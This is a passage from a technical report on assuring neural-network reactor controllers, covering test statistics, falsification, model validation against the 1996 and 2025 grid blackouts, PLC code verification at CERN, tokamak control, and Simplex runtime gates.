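| 95 percent | 0 |

An assessor who starts at 90 percent confidence can skip about three quarters of the runs, and one who starts at 95 percent needs none, so the number of runs depends heavily on the starting confidence. A short test adds almost nothing to that confidence. For example, 2,000 clean runs raise it from 90 percent to 90.4 percent.

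The reduction in test runs is much larger if the safety case needs only a failure probability averaged over the assessor's uncertainty. With the same 90 percent prior probability that the controller is perfect and the same 2,000 clean runs, the average is at most about 2 in 100,000, which meets the target. In the least favourable case, that average combines a 96 percent chance of a perfect controller with a 4 percent chance of one that reaches the trip level about once every four years. ONR asks for 95 to 99 percent statistical confidence, so a British inspector might well refuse to accept an average over those two possibilities.

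A closed-loop proof on a simplified reactor model is a reasonable source for a figure of 90 percent, since the catalogue then tests the same controller on a more detailed model. An earlier clean catalogue from the same simulator is not a reasonable source if the engineers will count those runs again in *n*. Neither the proof nor the tests can remove a doubt that affects both, such as whether the two models share a mistaken xenon equation.

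### Two thousand rod commands

Lee and colleagues tested a language model that moves control rods on 2,000 simulated power changes. After training on 100,000 scenarios, it brought final power within 5 percent of the target in 1,947 runs (97.4 percent) and never missed by more than 10 percent. Misses that large were more common with less training data, occurring in 771 runs for the version trained on 1,000 scenarios and in 89 (or 80, going by the percentage they report) for the version trained on 10,000.

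The finding that no run at the largest size had an error above 10 percent looks sound. Lee and colleagues also report that 1 percent of runs had errors above about 7.2 percent, which is consistent with that finding and with the 53 runs that had errors above 5 percent. But elsewhere they put the worst error below 2 percent, which can't be right given those 53 runs.

None of the 2,000 runs had a miss above 10 percent, which by the zero-failure bound supports a failure probability below 0.15 percent. That figure applies only to targets drawn in the same way and runs with the same starting state. Every run began at full power with one bank of control rods at step 180 and the other at step 100. The model's input includes the present power and the target power but not the rod positions, so the model would presumably give the same command wherever the rods were.

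To investigate this, Lee and colleagues trained another version on two starting states and included the rod positions in its input. They tested it 2,000 times from each state.

| Model and starting state | Within 5 percent of target | Within 10 percent | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, original start | 97.4% | 100% | Conflicting figures, below 10% |
| Two-start model, original start | 99.6% | 99.9% | 10.5% |
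| Two-start model, start with the banks swapped | 90.3% | 98.2% | 21.2% |

From the swapped start, about 36 runs, or 1.8 percent, missed by more than 10 percent. That is twelve times the 0.15 percent that the original catalogue supports for its own starting state. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference between the two starts to the simulated core, where one bank moves six rod assemblies and the other four, so each step of the larger bank has a bigger effect. The two-start version is a different network, so its results don't measure how the original would perform from the swapped start. They do show that changing the starting state can matter a great deal even for a network trained on the new one.

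The scoring also leaves out most of what happens during a manoeuvre. The simulator accepts one command, calculates the whole transient and returns the final power. The model gets no measurements during the transient and can't correct its command, so "closed-loop" in the paper means only that a simulator carried out the command. If power rose well past the target and came back before the end, the run would still count as a success. To check a limit such as 105 percent, engineers would have to record the peak power.

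Lee and colleagues distinguish performance on the tested task, reliability within the sampled distribution, and safety for deployment. They claim that their tests show only the first two.

### A thousand two-day runs

Beja-Battais and colleagues set a harder test for their networks, which imitate a predictive controller for the boron in the coolant. Each run lasts two days with the network in control throughout, and it fails if the axial offset goes outside its limit even for a moment. The network's input has 52 numbers: 14 slow variables such as xenon, 8 fast ones such as power, and 30 values of upcoming operating conditions. Testing every combination of ten values for each number would take 10⁵² runs, so nobody could cover the envelope with a catalogue of evenly spaced cases.

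The researchers trained the networks on about 80,000 examples from 260 simulated two-day trajectories, then added 100 trajectories for each network. They tested the networks on 1,000 new runs from the same random generator, which imitates realistic demand, low at night and high in the mornings and evenings. These schedules were new to the networks but not unusual, and the researchers say this isn't a strict test on unfamiliar conditions.

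| Network | Failed runs out of 1,000, network alone | Failed runs with the optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| One shared internal representation, 64 units | 59 | 0 |
| One shared internal representation, 128 units | 78 | 4 |
| Separate representations for slow, fast and external variables | 22 | 0 |
| The same, with an extra training penalty on correlation | 47 | 0 |
| The expert controller | Not applicable | 0 |

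The larger shared network did worse than the smaller one. If a plant repeated such two-day schedules all year, even the best network would break the limit about four times. Most of the violations were small, and leaving this band is not in itself an accident. But the researchers treat the limit as strict, and it would also be strict in a safety case that relied on it.

In the failure described in detail, power had been rising for some time when, about 15 hours into the run, a late request reversed the demand. The best network, acting alone, let the axial offset fall below its lower limit, while the expert controller kept it within the band. A grid operator can make such a request on any day, but a catalogue of smooth daily schedules might not include one.

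When the network only supplies the optimiser's initial guess, the optimiser still calculates the command. Three of the four combinations then had no failures, and computation took about 15 percent less time than with the expert alone. Beja-Battais and colleagues write that the solver certifies feasibility here. The four failures with the largest network suggest that the solver doesn't always succeed, perhaps because it stops after at most 30 iterations. Completing 1,000 runs without a failure supports a failure probability below 0.3 percent per run, which still allows about one violation every two years.

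### How a catalogue misleads

Repeatedly using the same catalogue to choose between networks can make a pass misleading. Passing 1,000 random scenarios without a failure supports a claim that the failure probability is below 0.3 percent. Suppose engineers train 100 networks independently and each fails on 0.4 percent of manoeuvres. Each network has only a 1.8 percent chance of passing every scenario, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does so is 84 percent. If the engineers select that network and report its pass, its true failure probability is still above the limit they claim. A hundred training runs is not many. Beja-Battais and colleagues compared 91 ways of dividing up the internal representation, though they used imitation error on validation data, not results in the test runs. As a further safeguard, a builder could have somebody else keep the final scenarios until the network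 is frozen.

A less visible problem is that similar scenarios add little evidence. Suppose engineers build a catalogue of 2,000 scenarios by making 50 slight variations of each of 40 recorded days. If the variations of a day nearly always pass or fail together, the catalogue provides little more evidence than 40 independent runs. The zero-failure bound is then about 7.5 percent rather than 0.15 percent. Repeating an identical scenario adds no evidence, because the same network on the same deterministic simulator gives the same result every time.

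The mix of scenarios affects the measured failure rate even when each scenario is independent and realistic. Lee and colleagues' model came within 5 percent of the target in every medium and large change of power, but in only 86 percent of changes smaller than 10 percent. If all 53 misses in the 2,000 runs were small changes, then small changes made up about 380 of the runs, or 19 percent. At a plant where they made up 80 percent of the manoeuvres, the same model would miss about 11 percent of the time instead of 2.6 percent. An engineer who quotes either figure has to say which mix of manoeuvres it describes.

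Some conditions in service won't belong to the tested mix at all. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, propose assuming that the network fails every time this happens. If *q* is the chance of a case outside the tested scope, then

total failure probability ≤ *p*·(1 − *q*) + *q*.

One example is a network that recognises stop signs and may miss at most 0.2 percent of them. If it misses fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 representative images, we can be 99.99 percent confident that it meets this limit. If 0.05 percent of signs in service are outside the tested scope, for example because the car has crossed a border, the limit for the tested part falls to about 0.15 percent.

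The load-following controller can tolerate far fewer manoeuvres outside the catalogue's scope. If 1 manoeuvre in 100,000 is out of scope, it uses up half the permitted failures, and the number of clean runs required doubles to 300,000. If 2 in 100,000 are, no amount of testing is enough. Kläs and colleagues admit that statistics alone usually can't provide *q*, so experts have to estimate it, and they should be pessimistic.

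A passed catalogue also leaves untested the failures that nobody listed. A computer can easily simulate every single outage in a grid with 10,000 elements, but there are about 50 million possible double outages (10,000 × 9,999 / 2). At a tenth of a second each, simulating them all for one operating point would take one core 58 days. Repeating this for every hour of a year would take about 1,400 years, so planners select the double outages that they consider plausible or severe. The simultaneous trip of ten reactors with the same neural network is a tenfold outage, and there are about 3 × 10³³ of those, too many for a computer to go through. Someone therefore has to notice during the hazard analysis that the ten reactors share a network.

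### Searching for failures on purpose

Dong and colleagues distinguish assessment testing, which estimates how reliable a system is, from debug testing, which tries to find as many failures as possible. The zero-failure bound applies to assessment testing. Random draws are a poor method for debug testing, since most are easy cases that the controller handles well.

Falsification is a directed form of debug testing. For the illustrative controller, engineers define a margin of 105 minus the peak power in a run. An optimiser selects a manoeuvre, the simulator returns the margin, and the optimiser uses it to search for a manoeuvre with a smaller margin. If the margin falls below zero, the engineers have a counterexample that they can replay and study.

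The gain can be enormous. Suppose the controller exceeds 105 percent only when all six numbers that describe a manoeuvre are in the top tenth of their ranges, and that manoeuvres in service spread evenly over those ranges. The failure probability is one in a million, and 150,000 random runs have about a 14 percent chance of finding a failure. If each number by itself steadily raises peak power, a search that tries ten values of one number, keeps the worst and moves on to the next will find a failure within 60 runs. (This controller meets the target of 2 in 100,000 comfortably, yet the claim that it never fails in the envelope is false.)

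The earlier comparison of sampling with optimisation on a 118-bus grid found a similar gap. The worst line overload found by the solver was about 33 times larger than the worst found by sampling. Because the solver worked on the equations, it could also bound the worst case, apart from the shortcut about inactive units. A falsification tool usually works only from simulation results, so it cannot rule out a worse case.

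Adaptive stress testing extends the search to sequences of disturbances. At each step, a reinforcement learning algorithm chooses a disturbance, such as sensor noise or a new demand. It receives a reward for causing a failure, minus a penalty that grows as the disturbances become less likely. If the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, a failure that needs one 1-in-1,000 disturbance has a penalty of 6.9, and one that needs three independent 1-in-100 disturbances has a penalty of 13.8. The algorithm therefore favours the more probable failure, which is generally the one a designer should fix first.

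If the search runs for a month and finds no failure, the engineers have learned only that this optimiser, from these starting points and with these numbers to vary, didn't reach one. If peak power stays near 102 percent everywhere except in one small region, the optimiser has no slope to follow and does no better than chance. It also can't find a failure caused by a frozen sensor if sensor faults aren't among the things it can vary. The engineers can't use the month's runs in the zero-failure bound, because the optimiser chose them rather than drawing them at random from operation.

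### Estimating rare failures

Rare-event methods also concentrate on difficult cases, but they account for how likely those cases are, so the result is still a probability. In importance sampling, engineers simulate difficult manoeuvres more often than they occur in practice and give each one less weight in the result to compensate.

Suppose one manoeuvre in 1,000 includes a sudden reversal of demand, like the one that defeated the boron network. The engineers simulate 10,000 manoeuvres with a reversal and 10,000 without. Reversals make up half of the test but only 0.1 percent of operation, so each failure among them counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a failure. If 50 reversals fail and nothing else does, the estimated failure probability is

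50 × 0.002 / 20,000 = 0.000005, or 5 in a million.

That is well below the target of 2 in 100,000. However, the 10,000 failure-free runs without a reversal only support an upper bound of 0.03 percent on the failure probability for ordinary manoeuvres, which is 15 times the target. Importance sampling has increased the engineers' confidence mainly about reversals.

Simulation testing is far more useful when combined with a proof. If a closed-loop proof covers all the ordinary manoeuvres, only reversals can fail. Assuming that 1 in 1,000 manoeuvres is a reversal, up to 2 percent of reversals may fail within the target. Engineers can support that limit at 95 percent confidence with 150 clean runs of reversals, instead of the 150,000 runs they would need without the proof. If reversals turn out to happen in 1 manoeuvre in 100, the engineers need 1,500 clean runs.

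Subset simulation doesn't require anyone to know beforehand which manoeuvres are difficult. It reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events. For example, engineers might first simulate 1,000 random manoeuvres and keep the 100 with the highest peak power. They then make small random changes to these to produce 900 new manoeuvres. They reject any change that takes the peak below the lowest of those 100, and they accept a change less often if it makes the manoeuvre less likely to occur in service. Then they keep the worst 100 of the resulting 1,000 and repeat the process.

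| Peak power above | Share of runs at this stage | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 102.5 percent | 10 percent | 1 in 10 |
| 104 percent | 10 percent | 1 in 100 |
| 105.5 percent | 10 percent | 1 in 1,000 |
| 107.5 percent | 10 percent | 1 in 10,000 |
| 110 percent (trip) | 20 percent | 2 in 100,000 |

This takes 1,000 + 4 × 900 = 4,600 runs, whereas plain random sampling would need about 500,000 to produce ten failures. But the new manoeuvres resemble the ones they came from, so the result is an estimate whose error is hard to judge, not a bound like 3/*n*.

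The method also assumes that manoeuvres similar to a failing one will produce high but harmless power peaks. Suppose a particular combination of old fuel and a delayed signal takes power to the trip level, while every similar manoeuvre peaks at only 101 percent. The engineers would discard those similar manoeuvres at the first stage, and the final figure would omit the failure unless one of the first 1,000 runs happened to include that combination.

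## Showing that the model matches the plant and the installed controller

Proof and simulation both apply to a model, not to the reactor itself. Engineers therefore also have to show that the model behaves like the plant, and that the network they analysed behaves like the program on the controller.

### Where the gap comes from

The analysis has to account for every known difference between the model and the plant. In a proof, each difference becomes a disturbance or parameter that may take any value within stated limits, while in a simulation, engineers draw a value for each run. The figures below for the load-following controller are invented.

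| Source of the gap | In a proof | In a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified physics, such as a model without xenon | An extra push on power of up to 0.01 points a second | A more detailed core model, with a xenon level drawn for each run |
| Ageing | Any control rod strength within 10 percent of nominal | A rod strength drawn for each run |
| Sensor faults | Any reading within 0.5 points of true power | An error drawn for each run, sometimes a frozen reading |
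| Delays | Any delay up to 2 seconds | A delay drawn for each run |
| Unmodelled equipment | A larger push, if someone has measured the effect | Nothing, until someone adds the equipment |

Engineers can often convert one kind of gap into another, such as a delay into an error in power. If withdrawing the rods at full speed raises power by 0.2 points a second, a stop command that arrives 2 seconds late adds at most 0.4 points. A frozen sensor can cause an error larger than the 0.5-point limit, so the safety case needs a separate argument for it.

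Redrawing an error at every simulation step can make its effect look smaller than it is. Near its target, the two-unit plant from the closed-loop section reduces any deviation to 0.7 of its previous value at each step. A constant push of 0.3 per step holds the deviation at 1, since 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 = 1. If the simulator instead draws a new push between −0.3 and 0.3 at every step, the pushes mostly cancel, and the deviation is typically about 0.24. An error in the modeled rod strength pushes in the same direction all day, so engineers should draw it once per run and keep it fixed.

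### Measuring the error and repeating the proof

Engineers can set the limits in the proof from plant data.

1. They state the domain, such as 50 to 100 percent power with fuel of any age.
2. They record the plant throughout that domain and set some of the records aside.
3. They start the model from each recorded state, give it the recorded rod movements, and compare its prediction with the next measurement. The difference is the residual error.
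4. They raise the disturbance bound until it covers the largest residual, with some allowance for what the records missed.
5. They repeat the proof with the new bound, then check the bound against the records they set aside.

Suppose a closed-loop proof replaces an assumed 3-point rise in reactor power after rod withdrawal stops with a calculated rise of 2.4 points. Withdrawal stops at a reading of 101.5 percent and the sensor may read 0.5 points low, so power could peak at 101.5 + 0.5 + 2.4 = 104.4 percent, which is 0.6 points below the limit of 105 percent.

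The proof assumed that unmodelled effects raise power by at most 0.01 points a second. If the reactor's own feedback removes 2 percent of any excess each second, these effects add up to at most 0.01 / 0.02 = 0.5 points, which the 2.4-point coast-up already includes. Plant records then show effects of up to 0.025 points a second, which can add up to 0.025 / 0.02 = 1.25 points. The coast-up becomes 2.4 − 0.5 + 1.25 = 3.15 points and the peak 105.15 percent, which removes the margin even though the network is unchanged.

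The engineers could stop withdrawal at 101.3 percent instead, which would lower the peak to 104.95. They would then have to prove the output limit again from 101.3 upwards, and the network may fail the new proof because it was trained for 101.5. They could also restrict the envelope if the large residuals occur only during fast changes in demand.

The new bound is only the largest push in the records. If those records cover 300 independent manoeuvres, the zero-failure arithmetic gives 95 percent confidence that at most 1 percent of manoeuvres exceed it. At 500 manoeuvres a year, up to five a year could fall outside the proof. Most of them would probably stay well below the trip level, but the safety case permits only 0.01 challenges a year. Doubling the bound to 0.05 for safety would raise the coast-up to 4.4 points, and withdrawal would have to stop at 100.1 percent, leaving hardly any room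 to run at full power. A physical argument for why the push can't exceed 0.025 would support the bound much better than another hundred records would.

The records also come from a plant under its old controller. A PID loop may never have moved the rods in the pattern that the neural controller uses, so the residuals give little information about the model's accuracy for that pattern. Stiasny, Chevalier and colleagues warn in a power-systems paper, also called *Closing the Loop*, that good test scores for networks trained on simulations can mislead in the same way.

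### Two blackouts

On the hot afternoon of 10 August 1996, the western North American grid was carrying a lot of power from the Pacific Northwest to California. Several lines sagged into trees and tripped, and then generators at McNary Dam on the Columbia River tripped too. Power on the lines to California began to swing about once every four seconds. The swings grew until the grid broke into four islands, and about 7.5 million customers lost power.

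When engineers simulated the same sequence with the standard planning model, the swings died away, so the model had wrongly shown the grid to be stable. To reproduce the recordings, they had to change how the model represented the controls of a long direct-current line, the response of large thermal power stations, and the electric motors among the loads.

An error like this can look small over one swing but grow large over many. Suppose each swing is 5 percent smaller than the last in the model and 5 percent larger on the real grid. After one swing, the two differ by a tenth of the original size. After 20 swings, they have shrunk to 36 percent of the original size in the model and grown to 265 percent on the real grid. Engineers who validate a model should therefore compare long runs as well as single steps.

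The corrected model's match with one recording doesn't show that each adjustment was right, because with so many adjustments available, several different combinations might have matched it. Checking each adjustment requires data from other events and tests on individual generators. A large programme of generator tests followed in the west, and the North American validation standards now require similar checks.

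The blackout in Spain and Portugal is weaker evidence about models. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, both mainland grids collapsed after rising voltages disconnected one generator after another. ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, summarises its expert panel's final report in *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026). The panel found many interacting causes, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and rapid reductions in output, but the summary does not list inaccurate models among them.

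The reports do show that some plants behaved differently from what planners had assumed. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), states that its daily calculations always assume that every generator meets its legal obligations, which for some include controlling voltage. Modern Power Systems reproduces an example from the expert panel in which the reactive power provided differed from what was requested. According to EnergyMagz, the Spanish government's report found that some plants assigned to voltage control produced reactive power when they should have reduced it. Some generators also disconnected before voltage passed the regulatory threshold, according to minister Sara Aagesen, quoted by Strategic Energy.

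Who was at fault remains in dispute. According to Power Technology, Red Eléctrica's parent company said that its calculations showed enough voltage control and that conventional plants failed to provide it. The government's report found too little voltage control capacity, partly because nobody replaced one of the ten scheduled units after it broke down the day before. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, notes that the effectiveness of simulations for planning voltage depends on accurate models and timely reassessment. Iberdrola and Endesa, two power companies with generators in Spain, paid for that review.

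The model for a neural controller should represent what the neighbouring equipment does, not what the grid code requires of it. EPRI also observed that voltage that morning was unusually sensitive to changes in generation, power transfers and the operators' own actions. In the earlier inverter example, if voltage were twice as sensitive as the model assumed, a controller designed to halve the voltage error at each step would instead make the swings grow, and the proof of stability would no longer apply.

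It is easy to leave small equipment out of a model. World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* describes manufacturers' data showing that many solar inverters tripped on overvoltage. It adds that small solar units can be sensitive to high voltage even when the transmission grid is within its limits. A model that contains only the transmission grid can't predict those trips. Measurements may also be missing. According to Digital Substation, the investigators had too few synchronised measuring devices to reconstruct the oscillations fully, so nobody can calculate a complete residual for that period.

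### From the verified network to the installed one

Even with a perfect plant model, the proof is about a list of weights, and the installed program that controls the rods may not match them exactly. For example, it may store the weights in a less precise number format. Suppose the last layer of the load-following network takes a weighted sum of 32 inputs between 0 and 1, and the installed version rounds each weight to the nearest 1/256. Each weight is then off by up to 1/512, and the output by up to 32/512 = 0.0625. If an output of 1 means full rod speed, the error can reach 6 percent of full speed, enough to turn a small insertion command into a withdrawal. Rounding to 16 binary places reduces the maximum error to about 0.0002.

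A nuclear safety case would need the verifier to run on the rounded weights anyway, but this doesn't account for the rounding of each sum. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A compiler that changes the order of additions can therefore change the output, usually by very little. Verifiers round too, so an upper bound computed as just below zero might really be just above it. Well-designed tools round every upper bound up and every lower bound down. Engineers can also require a margin, for example by proving that the output stays below −0.001.

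Translation errors can be much larger. Suppose the power sensor reports power as a whole number of tenths of a percent, so 101.7 percent arrives as 1,017. If the program divides this by 10 with whole-number division, the network receives 101. The network may then withdraw the rods while still satisfying its proved limit.

The hardware can also introduce faults. If one particular bit flips in a stored weight of 0.5, the weight becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸. A checksum that the controller recalculates regularly would catch this. Timing is less of a problem, because even a slow industrial computer can do 1,249 multiplications in a second. But if another task delays the calculation or a sensor message arrives late, the network acts on old data, and the proof has to account for that delay.

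### The cooling towers at CERN

Engineers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, have checked a neural controller both as a network and as industrial code (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code*). They believed nobody had done this before for code on a programmable logic controller (PLC), the rugged computer that runs most industrial plants.

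The network was meant for the towers that cool water for the Large Hadron Collider. Each tower has three modes. In ventilation mode, a fan blows air through falling water; in showering mode, the water falls without the fan; and in bypass mode, the water skips the spray. A predictive controller can choose the mode and fan speed that use the least energy, but it needs more memory and computing power than a PLC has, so the engineers trained the network to imitate it. This preliminary version has four inner layers of eight units and takes three temperatures as input. The engineers trained it in Keras, a Python library, and used a program to translate it into code for a Siemens PLC (slides by Fernández Adiego, *Formal verification of critical PLC programs and neural network controllers at CERN*).

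The researchers compared three tools: nnenum, a fast verifier that handles only neural networks; Z3, an SMT solver; and PLCverif, developed at CERN, which reads the PLC program itself and passes it to a model checker. The table gives the time each tool needed. Times in the first two rows are averages over several cases.

| Question | Answer | PLCverif | Z3 | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the network select the different modes? | Yes | 4,932 s | 454 s | Under 1 s |
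| Can the fan speed fall in each of four ranges? | Yes | 6,162 s | 1,741 s | Under 1 s |
| Can the fan leave its range of 60 to 100 percent in ventilation mode? | Yes | 2,469 s | 1,049 s | Not possible |
| Can higher temperatures take the network out of ventilation mode? | Yes | 144 s | 727 s | Under 1 s |
| Can a numerical overflow make a mode's score negative? | No | 11 s | Not possible | Not possible |
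| Can a slight change in temperature change the mode? | Yes | 3,517 s | 2,820 s | Not possible |

A "yes" is desirable in the first two rows, since a mode that the network never selects would suggest a design error. In the last row, a "yes" is unavoidable because any network that uses more than one mode has borders between them. The answers about fan range and higher temperatures are real failures. The researchers replayed PLCverif's counterexamples in Siemens' PLC simulator to make sure they weren't artefacts of the tool.

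nnenum's speed came at a price. The researchers had to copy the weights from the PLC code by hand, remove the final layer that turns scores into probabilities, and split the network in two because the tool accepts only one output. It couldn't check a question that involves both the mode and the fan speed, and its number types differ from the PLC's. PLCverif could express every question, including the one about overflow, which depends on how the PLC stores numbers.

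They also tested every combination of the three temperatures to one decimal place. There are 51 × 41 × 131 = 273,921 combinations, and running them all took 288 seconds, less than most of the PLCverif checks. But the tests ran in Python, so they did not check the installed code. They also omit readings such as 23.64 degrees, which the controller could receive unless the PLC rounds its inputs.

The printed assertions show how easily someone can encode a requirement wrongly. The one for fan range lacks the "not" that the others have, so even a correct network would violate it as printed. Ventilation also appears to be mode 0 in that assertion but mode 2 in the one on higher temperatures. These may be errors only in the paper, since the simulator confirmed a fan-range failure. The assertion on higher temperatures also tests just one reference point, which is much weaker than proving that warming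 never takes the network out of ventilation from any starting point.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues recommend using PLCverif as far as possible, then a network verifier, with a simulator to confirm the counterexamples. In a later CERN review, *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, Fink, Adiego and colleagues agree that checking the code for the final platform can find translation bugs that checking the design would miss. They also conclude that model checking doesn't suit deep networks or networks with many inputs. The load-following controller has twice as many units as the CERN network, so it might already be difficult to check with PLCverif. A workable alternative is to prove the limit for the network with a network verifier and separately bound the difference between the network and the code.

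PLCverif examines source code but not the compiler or the PLC itself. The study also covered only the network's decisions, not the resulting water temperature. CERN had not installed the network when *Functional Safety, Formal methods and Neural Networks at BE-ICS* (Fink and Fernández Adiego, 2023) described the project.

### Trials on the way to the plant

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the real controller to a computer that simulates the plant in real time and exchanges electrical signals with it. The test exposes wrong scaling, late messages and compiler errors, but it gives no new evidence about the plant, which is still simulated. Because the test runs in real time, one rig completes only about 500 manoeuvres of 17.5 hours in a year, and 500 clean runs support only the claim that the failure probability is below 0.6 percent. The rig is more useful for checking the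 desktop simulation. If the controller's commands on the rig match those in the desktop simulation for the same scenarios, apart from rounding, the engineers have better grounds for applying the results of their 150,000 fast desktop runs to the installed controller.

In shadow operation, the network receives live measurements from the real plant and calculates commands, but the existing controller keeps moving the rods. Engineers see how the network reacts to real noise and missing signals, and how often the plant leaves the envelope. The argument in the section on simulation depends on that frequency, which experts usually have to guess. If the plant stays inside the envelope for all 500 manoeuvres in a year, the upper limit on the frequency is 0.6 percent. Engineers can use this limit instead of a guess, but it is still 300 times the permitted failure probability of 2 in 100,000.

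The plant never responds to the network during shadow operation. If the network proposes withdrawing the rods slightly too far, the existing controller still moves them correctly, so the next measurement shows no effect of the mistake. A network can therefore make a thousand nearly correct proposals in a row during shadow operation and still let the plant drift away from demand once given control.

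Only a trial with the network in control can test that, and engineers can limit the risk by running it in stages. They might begin with constant power at 95 percent and rods limited to a tenth of normal speed, then allow small changes in demand, and finally the full range. The experiment on the PUR-1 research reactor resembled the first of these stages. Each stage also produces records of how the plant behaves under the neural controller, which the earlier records did not cover. A sensible condition for starting the next stage is that every residual stays within the bound used in the proof. If one exceeds it, the engineers return to the calculation before extending the trial.

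### Plasma control on tokamaks

A tokamak is a fusion device that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. In 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that a neural network trained entirely in simulation had controlled the plasma in the TCV tokamak in Lausanne without further training. The network set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It held the plasma in several shapes and also held two separate plasmas at once.

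The researchers had prepared for the gap by varying uncertain plasma properties during training, simulating delays and sensor noise, and penalising the network for entering states in which they distrusted the simulator. The penalty makes validation easier because the network is more likely to stay where the simulator is accurate, but it doesn't guarantee this.

TCV was a low-risk place to test this, because a discharge lasts a few seconds and a failure normally means losing only that discharge. The experiments showed that a controller trained in simulation can work on a complicated real machine, but there were far too few of them to establish a low failure probability, and they provided no formal guarantee.

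In 2024, a Princeton-led team used a neural controller on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego to steer the plasma away from an instability that can end a discharge. They trained the controller on a model learned from earlier DIII-D discharges. Such a model avoids some errors of simplified physics but is reliable only under conditions those discharges covered. In October 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it would work with Commonwealth Fusion Systems on control for SPARC, a tokamak then under construction. Until SPARC runs, no one can validate its simulator against plant records.

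## Limiting the controller while it runs

Restricting the rods to a tenth of their normal speed, as in the first stage of a trial, limits the harm a neural controller can do, even if no one understands its weights. A runtime gate applies the same idea permanently by checking each command the network proposes and switching to a simpler controller if a command fails. Engineers then have to prove properties of only the gate and the simpler controller, and can treat the network as a black box.

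A controller trained to stay within limits still needs a gate that enforces them while it runs. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) describes a load-following controller trained to stay within limits with high probability, and classes this as "constraint satisfaction encouraged".

### The Simplex design

The best-known arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. It has an unverified high-performance controller, a verified fallback, and a decision module that chooses between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the two controllers don't have to do the same job. For example, the reactor's fallback could ignore demand, bring power down to 95 percent and hold it there.

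A plant state is recoverable if the fallback can take over in that state and keep the plant safe from then on. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, give the switching rule. The gate must hand over to the fallback if the proposed command could

- take the plant into an unsafe state before the next decision, or
- leave it in an unrecoverable state at the next decision.

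The invented plant from the section on closed-loop proofs shows why this is enough. If the current deviation is *x*, the next is 1.2*x* + *u*, where the command *u* lies between −1 and 1. Deviations of 4.5 or more are unsafe. The two-unit controller from that section can be the fallback, because from any deviation up to 4 it keeps the next one at 3.8 or less. The gate permits a command only if the next deviation is at most 4. If the neural controller proposes *u* = 0.5 at *x* = 3, the next deviation would be 4.1, so the gate blocks the command. The fallback commands −1 instead, and the deviation drops to 2.6.

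Suppose the plant starts with a deviation of at most 4. At the next step, either the gate permits the command and the deviation stays at or below 4, or the fallback acts and the deviation is at most 3.8. The same argument applies to every later step, so the deviation never exceeds 4. The proof doesn't depend on how the neural controller computes *u*, so it still holds after the controller is retrained. It assumes that the gate receives the correct value of *x*, that the equation gives the next *x* correctly, and that the fallback can act at once.

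According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the fallback in the traditional design stays in control permanently once it takes over. The paper's own version can retrain the network while the fallback runs, then return control to it. Returning control too early makes it switch back and forth between the two, so Damare and colleagues wait until the plant seems unlikely to meet the switching condition for several steps.

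The fallback does not have to be verified in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that uses checks at run time instead. The general idea is to keep a fallback plan that has passed the check and replace it only when a new plan passes too.

### What the gate checks

The simplest gate is a fixed threshold, such as blocking rod withdrawal when the reading is above 101.5 percent. It needs only a comparison, but it does not account for what happens before the next check. At a reading of 101.4 percent, it allows full-speed withdrawal, which can raise power by 0.2 points in the next second. With 0.5 points of sensor error and a 3-point rise after withdrawal stops, power could peak at 105.1 percent, just over the limit.

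A one-step prediction gate includes that second. If *P* is the reading and *u* the proposed withdrawal speed as a fraction of full speed, the gate allows withdrawal only if

*P* + 0.5 + 0.2*u* + 3 ≤ 105.

The gate therefore allows full-speed withdrawal up to a reading of 101.3 percent. If a command fails the check, the gate can replace it with the fallback's command. Prebet and colleagues describe a less conservative option for networks that rank several actions, in which a "shield" picks the highest-ranked action that passes the check.

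Control barrier filters adjust a command instead of rejecting it. They use a function *h* that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and they limit how fast *h* may fall. For the reactor, engineers could choose *h* = 102 − *P*, which leaves 3 points for the coast-up. Ignoring sensor error and disturbances, *h* falls by 0.2*u* a second, so the filter solves

minimise (*u* − *u*_network)² subject to −0.2*u* + 0.05(102 − *P*) ≥ 0.

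The constraint simplifies to *u* ≤ 0.25(102 − *P*). At 100 percent power, the filter reduces a proposed withdrawal speed from 0.8 to 0.5. At 101 percent it allows at most 0.25, and at 102 percent it allows no withdrawal.

The optimisation is easy once engineers have a valid *h*. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes finding one as the main challenge, because the actuator must be able to carry out at least one permitted command at every point in the region. If engineers had chosen *h* = 105 − *P*, the filter would allow withdrawal at quarter speed at 104 percent, and power could keep rising to 107 percent.

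With many commands and constraints, the filter may also be too slow or change its output abruptly, as Mestres, Cortés and Sontag (2025) explain in *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations*. They design a smoother controller and train a neural network to approximate it. The basic approximation isn't guaranteed to satisfy the constraints everywhere, so using it as the filter would again mean relying on a network without that guarantee. They also suggest using the network's output as a starting point for an optimiser, which seems a better fit for a safety case.

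A reference governor checks the target given to an ordinary controller. It suits a neural network that proposes a power level and leaves the rods to a PID loop. If the last accepted target was *v* and the new request is *r*, the governor sends

*v* + κ(*r* − *v*)

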